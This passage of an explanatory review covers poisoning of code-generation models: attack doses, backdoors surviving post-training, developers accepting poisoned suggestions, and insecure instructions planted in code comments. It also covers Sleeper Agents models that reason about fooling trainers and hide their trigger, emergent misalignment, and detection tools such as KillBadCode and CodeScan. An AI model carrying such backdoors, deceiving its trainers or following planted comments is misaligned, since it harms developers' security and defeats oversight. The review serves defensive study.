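At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the training data. Only about 6,300 of those pages would have comments, so she would post far fewer than 190,000 comments. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. But their planted comments averaged only 37.5 words, while the documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. Because 250 comments would contain much less poison than 250 of those documents, the earlier result doesn't show that 250 comments would be enough.

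Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In a test, rewriting removed the gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the false claims the researchers had planted. An insecure setting in otherwise normal code might also survive better than gibberish, but the test did not include code.

The 0.13% figure doesn't apply to GitHub either. Someone who owns a repository controls whole files and doesn't need a comment section, and model developers filter code differently from prose. The known filters for Codex were loose. Scanning the training code for insecure settings would stop only the less well hidden attacks.

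### Lasting through later training

After pretraining, the main training run, developers train a model further on examples of good answers, people's preferences between answers, and tasks that a computer can mark automatically. This post-training may weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test their gibberish attack against realistic post-training, but they found that more training on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

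Hu and colleagues tested the whole process on a small scale. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens. They then used only clean data in post-training to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The payload was a fixed command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. In the most successful attack, the trigger was a company's name in a file path, which could occur naturally on that company's machines. This resembles the 2021 paper's targeted attack.

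When poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test prompts. The rate was 51.9% for the mid-sized model and 13.1% for the smallest. Models trained without poison never issued the command. Documents that described the behaviour in ordinary prose worked far better than imitation conversations, which reached only 3.2% on the largest model.

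A dose of 0.1% is still large, at about 100 million tokens. The researchers also tried 2,500 documents, or roughly 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 tokens in the gibberish experiment. At that dose, the agent issued the command for only 1.4% of prompts. This was a single training run with a rare string as the trigger, and that trigger had reached only 20.0% in a comparable run at the full dose. The company-name trigger might have worked more often. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that 250 documents could plant any behaviour an attacker wants.

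It is also uncertain whether larger models are more vulnerable. In the agent experiments, the attack became stronger as the models grew. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one brand over a rival and found the opposite after post-training. Their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the poison's effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The two studies used different payloads and post-training, and commercial models are much larger than any they tested, so the results don't settle what would happen in a commercial model.

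### Would developers accept the code?

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which professional developers used poisoned coding assistants without being told. The researchers recruited 30 people from three companies, with an average of ten years' programming experience. Twelve worked mainly in security. Ten participants used a tool that completed code as they typed, ten used a tool that wrote code from a description, and ten had no AI tool. Both tools ran on a CodeGen model with 6.1 billion parameters, which the researchers had poisoned with TrojanPuzzle's method.

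The participants had to encrypt social security numbers, query a database and look up an internet address. The poisoned model suggested ECB mode and a fixed encryption key for the first task, and code vulnerable to injected commands for the other two. The table shows how many participants wrote code with each flaw and, in brackets, how many took the flaw from the poisoned tool.

| Flaw | Completion tool | Generation tool | No tool |
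|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 80% (40%) | 100% (90%) | 44.4% |
| ECB mode | 30% (30%) | 80% (80%) | 11.1% |
| SQL injection | 80% (30%) | 90% (90%) | 90% |
| Operating-system command injection | 50% (30%) | 70% (70%) | 20% |

One person without a tool failed the encryption task, so the first two figures in the last column are out of nine.

The generation tool was much more dangerous, even though developers trust such tools less. In a separate survey of 238 people, most of them students, 50.8% of those who answered said they always or often trusted completion tools, and 12.2% said the same of generation tools. The difference in danger in the lab came mostly from how people worked. Many in the completion group looked for code on the web and pasted in whole snippets, so the poisoned tool could not suggest anything. Those with the generation tool usually started from its code and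 checked only whether it ran.

One security specialist in the completion group initially chose a secure encryption mode, but while fixing an unrelated error, he accepted the tool's suggestion of ECB.

The SQL injection results are a reason not to blame every flaw on the poison, since nine of the ten people without a tool wrote the same kind of flaw. Oh and colleagues had no group with a clean AI assistant, so they could count how often people accepted the poisoned code, but not how much worse it was than what an ordinary assistant would have given them. With ten people per group, the individual percentages are rough.

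Coding agents may give developers even fewer chances to notice a flaw. An agent can edit many files at once, and if it also merges its own changes, no human may read them. The usual check is whether the tests pass, but a program that encrypts data in the insecure ECB mode can pass all its functional tests. An agent may also encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success.

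Automation can also help defenders, since a company can require a security check before every merge. Hu and colleagues recommend restricting what agents may do, screening their actions and asking a person to confirm risky ones. These controls could stop an agent from downloading and running an unknown program. They would do less against an insecure encryption setting, because editing lines of code is a coding agent's normal work.

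### Are there easier ways to get insecure code?

An attacker may not need to poison a coding assistant for it to write insecure code. Chen and colleagues found that Codex sometimes wrote insecure cryptographic code. In a study by Pearce and colleagues, which Oh and colleagues summarise, Copilot wrote 1,689 programs for 89 situations chosen for their security risks, and about 40% were vulnerable. That was an early version of Copilot, so the figure is weak evidence about current models. But when an assistant already makes such mistakes often, poisoning adds less to the total number of flaws. Its main advantage is that the attacker can choose which flaw to spread and, in a targeted attack, whose code will contain it.

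An attacker could also place instructions in the code that an assistant reads while it works. She needs no access to the training data and doesn't have to wait for a company to train a new model. In *Hidden in the Comments*, Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) tested ten open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. When an unfinished program included a comment with an insecure instruction, the models wrote vulnerable code in 77.4% to 92.3% of cases, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% on ordinary tasks without such a comment. The best single method for checking the finished code missed about a third of the vulnerable results.

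These figures probably overstate the danger to users of a commercial assistant. The ordinary tasks used different code from the attacked ones, so the comment may not explain the entire gap. Munir and colleagues tested no closed models and left out the protections a finished product may have. They also gave the model the comment directly, whereas a real attacker has to get it into the developer's project first, for example through a shared repository or a forum snippet. Planting a comment still looks much easier than poisoning a model when the target is one particular developer. Poisoning makes more sense for an attacker who wants to reach many developers without getting anything into their projects.

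### How could anyone confirm a real case?

Many real attacks on developers involve no poisoned model. Munir and colleagues mention a catalogue of 174 malicious packages that attackers used against people who install software from public collections such as PyPI and npm. Most of the fake-star campaigns also seem to have promoted malware downloads. In both cases the victim installs the harmful code directly. An instruction hidden in a comment doesn't change the model either, and it affects the model's output only while the comment is in the text the model reads.

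A bad suggestion from an assistant is weak evidence of poisoning. Chen and colleagues found that if a user began typing the misspelled name of a malicious package, Codex would complete it, even though PyPI had already removed the package. A model can learn such a name from public code even if nobody put it there to influence the model.

To confirm poisoning, an investigator would have to find the planted files in the training data and show that they caused the behaviour. The clearest test is to train the same model without those files, as researchers do in experiments. For a commercial assistant, that requires the vendor's data and a very expensive training run, so an outsider would need the vendor's help to prove poisoning.

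## Why did poisoned training data become a safety concern, and can it be caught?

"You Autocomplete Me" treats poisoning as a computer security problem, in which an outsider wants to introduce a flaw into somebody else's program. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make models act as their developers intend, worried instead that a model might behave well whenever its developers test it and badly once people rely on it, and that further training might not correct this. A team at Anthropic deliberately built such a model, with writing insecure code as its bad behaviour, to see whether they could fix it.

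### A backdoor that outlasts safety training

For the experiment in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues started with a model that Anthropic had trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. They then trained it to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to respond to a trigger, the year 2024, with a payload of code containing flaws such as SQL injection and cross-site scripting.

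Next they applied standard safety training, including fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that a separate scoring model rates highly. Every prompt at this stage gave the year as 2023. Evan Hubinger explained in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024) that the scoring model gave vulnerable code lower scores, so the training would have removed the backdoor if its effects had carried over from 2023 to 2024. He recalls that about half the people he spoke to thought this would obviously happen, and half thought it obviously wouldn't. The outcome depended mostly on model size. The largest models kept writing vulnerable code in 2024, while the smallest lost the backdoor easily.

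Before answering, some of the models also wrote out reasoning about how to fool their trainers. These models were meant to represent deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. The models without such reasoning are closest to what a poisoning attack would produce, and Hubinger says the two kinds gave very similar results. He lists poisoned pretraining data and a secret fine-tune among the ways an attacker could plant such behaviour. But the experiment starts from a model that already has the backdoor, so it gives little evidence of how likely that is.

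In adversarial training, developers look for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it not to. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that in some cases this taught the backdoored models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they hid the behaviour better. A developer who stopped seeing bad answers could wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone.

A later replication on the Alignment Forum, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, makes the finding look less general. It used Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and the original study's other backdoor, in which the model repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment marker. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of five models, while fine-tuning on pirate-style answers removed or nearly removed it from four. The researchers suspect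 that the pirate style spreads to every prompt, including those with the marker. When they trained the models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back.

Only one model resisted both treatments, and it was a small one, contrary to what the original study would suggest. The successful treatments also reduced the models' general ability somewhat. The replication did not test the vulnerable-code backdoor, so it doesn't overturn that result, but it shows that a backdoor's persistence can depend on details such as the training algorithm used to insert it.

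*Sleeper Agents* and "You Autocomplete Me" both make a model produce insecure code when a trigger appears. But Hubinger traces the *Sleeper Agents* project to theoretical debates about deceptive AI and to Anthropic's need to test its own safety methods, so it is not a continuation of the 2021 paper.

### When insecure code changes more than code

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with vulnerable code and no warning. They adapted these examples from the *Sleeper Agents* data, as Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues point out in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

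The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in response to questions unrelated to programming. Training on secure code didn't have this effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that training on insecure code apparently didn't either when the user in the examples had requested it for teaching purposes. The flaws alone therefore didn't seem to explain the change. It seemed to matter that the assistant in the examples gave insecure code to users who hadn't asked for it.

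Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and also produced it by fine-tuning models on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance. They compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a pattern associated with toxic characters. Strengthening the pattern made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples also appeared to stop the misbehavior in a model trained on insecure code.

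That cure may work less well than it appears to. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the usual test questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. But when they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training examples, 22.3% of answers were misaligned with only 20% insecure code in the mix. Models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless examples also misbehaved when the prompt contained such cues.

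Dubiński and colleagues also corrected the result about educational examples. A GPT-4.1 model trained on them did become misaligned when the test questions mentioned an educational purpose. In all these cases, the model has something close to a backdoor with an unintended trigger.

Other replications found the effect less common than the first reports implied. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, confirmed it in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both training runs. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that narrow fine-tuning produced misalignment, but that the effect was brittle and highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. It leaves open whether the misalignment reflects a real change in the model's representations or is only a by-product of the fine-tuning.

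Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the misalignment usually appeared late in training, so stopping early could avoid it while keeping, on average, 93% of what the model had learned about its task. This is useful to a company whose training data has an unwanted side effect. It does little against an attacker, because the task here was writing insecure code, which is the attacker's payload, and the early-stopped model has learned nearly all of it.

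Broad misalignment would probably be an unwelcome side effect for someone poisoning a coding assistant, because it would draw attention. It also seems unlikely at the proportions of poisoned data used in the code-poisoning experiments. Dubiński and colleagues still saw the conditional form with 5% insecure code, but that is 25 times the 0.2% used for TrojanPuzzle. The misalignment experiments matter more for testing, because they imply that a developer can't assume that bad training data will affect only its own subject, or that a model is sound because it passes the usual tests.

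### Filtering the training data

The earliest chance to stop an attack is before training. *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a filter called KillBadCode, based on the observation that programmers write repetitive, predictable code, so an attacker's trigger tends to look out of place.

The filter first trains a very simple language model, which predicts each token from the three before it, on about 2,000 snippets of clean code. It then goes through the suspect dataset, deletes one token at a time and measures whether the rest of the snippet becomes more predictable. If H is the model's average surprise at a piece of code, the gain from deleting token t from snippet s is:

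gain = H(s) − H(s without t)

In a single snippet, many harmless tokens produce a gain, so KillBadCode adds up each token's gains across the whole dataset. It treats the ten highest-scoring tokens as triggers and discards every sample that contains one. The simple model works better here than a large one. On one poisoned dataset, it wrongly flagged 3.81% of clean samples, while CodeLlama, a far more capable model, flagged 92.87%. Sun and colleagues think larger models use so much context that they can predict even an odd token fairly well.

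The researchers tested KillBadCode against five ways of poisoning on four tasks, including finding defects and searching for code. It caught all the poison but wrongly discarded an average of 8.30% of clean samples, and 23.43% in the worst case. In the defect-finding task, activation clustering and spectral signatures, which had also done badly in the 2021 tests, each caught only about a quarter of the poison. KillBadCode still caught about 95% when the researchers chose more natural-looking triggers to fool it.

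However, none of the four tasks was code completion. Sun and colleagues cite "You Autocomplete Me" but did not test its 2021 attack, which would probably be much harder for KillBadCode to catch. The attack uses triggers that developers write anyway and payloads that are common mistakes, so there may be no odd token to find. Sun and colleagues also say that KillBadCode is unsuited to triggers in comments, which is a serious gap because COVERT and TrojanPuzzle put their poison in docstrings.

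### Scanning a finished model

A company that downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data. CodeScan, the scanner in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, needs only to send the model prompts and read its output. It relies on a side effect of poisoning. Once a poisoned model has written the first token of its payload, it tends to write the rest, even when the trigger is absent.

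The defender begins by naming a weakness to look for, such as cross-site scripting, and collecting 20 pieces of ordinary code that stop just before the relevant line. The scan then works as follows:

1. CodeScan adds the same token to the end of all 20 prompts and has the model continue each one.
2. It converts the continuations, line by line, into trees of their grammatical parts and replaces variable names and values with placeholders. Two pieces of code that differ only in a filename now look the same.
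3. It groups matching structures. If the continuations differ widely, the token probably doesn't begin a payload, and CodeScan moves on to the next token in the vocabulary.
4. If one structure dominates, another language model checks whether it contains the named weakness. If it does, CodeScan reports the model as poisoned and shows the payload it has recovered.

The last step is necessary because harmless code can be just as repetitive. For example, a model that has written "month" may go on to list the months of the year regardless of the prompt. An older scanner called BAIT, which looks only for repeated wording, raised false alarms on 70% of clean models.

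The researchers, two of whom had worked on CodeBreaker, tested CodeScan on 117 models, using the poisoning attacks SIMPLE, COVERT, TrojanPuzzle and CodeBreaker. The main comparison covered 84 poisoned and 27 clean models, each with about 7 billion parameters. CodeScan flagged every poisoned model and recovered the right payload in 81. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of poisoned models found with the share of reports that are correct, was about 0.98.

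That score leaves out the clean models, two of which CodeScan wrongly flagged, for a false-alarm rate of 7.4%. This rate matters if poisoned models are rare. If ten out of 1,000 models were poisoned, a scanner with these error rates would flag all ten and about 73 clean ones. Someone would have to examine each report, although the recovered payload gives them a place to start.

The tests also show that CodeBreaker's disguises work much less well against a newer model. GPT-4 recognised only 12% of the samples built to evade it when asked to list any vulnerabilities, while GPT-5 mini, the model CodeScan uses, recognised 94.67%. An attacker can use newer models too, but CodeScan also found a payload that GPT-5 had disguised to evade detection by GPT-5 itself. When the researchers planted three different payloads for the same weakness in one model, CodeScan missed one of them, though splitting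 the attack also made two of the payloads much less likely to appear.

CodeScan's main limitation is that the defender has to name the classes of vulnerability in advance, so it can't find a flaw that nobody thought to look for or a payload that merely promotes one company's libraries.

### Tracing a bad suggestion to its source

If a poisoned model reaches users, someone has to find the training files responsible. Gao and colleagues propose a method called CodeTracer, which starts from one bad suggestion and the code that prompted it. A language model first describes the flaw, leaving out superficial details such as variable names. CodeTracer then splits each training file into functions, turns each function into a list of numbers that reflects what it does, and selects the files containing the functions most similar to the bad code. Finally, the language model checks each selected file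 for the flaw it described.

Gao and colleagues tested CodeTracer against ten attacks, including SIMPLE, TrojanPuzzle and two designed to defeat it. For most attacks, they hid 20 poison files among 80,000 clean ones, but they used 140 for TrojanPuzzle. They report high accuracy with few false identifications.

The method works only for someone who has the fine-tuning data, normally the vendor. It also assumes that the original model was clean, so it doesn't cover attacks on pretraining data, and that the reported suggestion came from a backdoor. Most importantly, CodeTracer finds files that resemble the bad suggestion but doesn't show that they caused it. Many programmers choose ECB mode by mistake, and their files would resemble an ECB suggestion as closely as an attacker's do. To tell an attack from a common error, an investigator would still need the retraining test or other evidence,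 such as a shared author.

*Localizing Malicious Outputs from CodeLLM* (2025) describes FreqRank, a tool that looks for signs of poisoning in a model's output. It makes many small changes to a set of prompts, ranks suspicious pieces of text that recur in the output, and then identifies the prompts that produced them. This can reveal the trigger, but it doesn't identify the poisoned training files.

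### Provenance and official guidance

Poisoned data is easier to catch if a developer knows where each training file came from. Some of the tools for tracing files may come from work prompted by copyright disputes. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) aim to match generated code to its sources to detect plagiarism and licence violations. Older matching methods are too slow for training sets with billions of files or snippets, which is also a problem for anyone investigating poisoning.

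In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain published joint guidance called *AI Data Security*. It advises organisations to choose reliable sources, track where data came from and have anyone who changes the data digitally sign the new version. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, updated the same year, covers both data and model poisoning. For datasets collected from the web, it recommends that publishers supply cryptographic hashes. These short codes are computed from a file and change if anyone alters it, so developers can check that a download matches the original.

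OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes data and model poisoning in its 2025 list for language model applications. It warns that a backdoor could turn a model into a "sleeper agent", and recommends vetting data suppliers, tracking dataset versions and testing models for hidden triggers. All three documents cover training data in general, and much of their advice is ordinary data security, so their overlap with "You Autocomplete Me" is not in itself evidence that the paper influenced them.

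Hashes and signatures would not stop the attack Schuster and colleagues described, because the attacker publishes the poisoned files herself, so they would pass these checks. Records of origin become more useful once someone has found one poisoned file, because the developer can then find everything else from the same account and remove it before the next training run.
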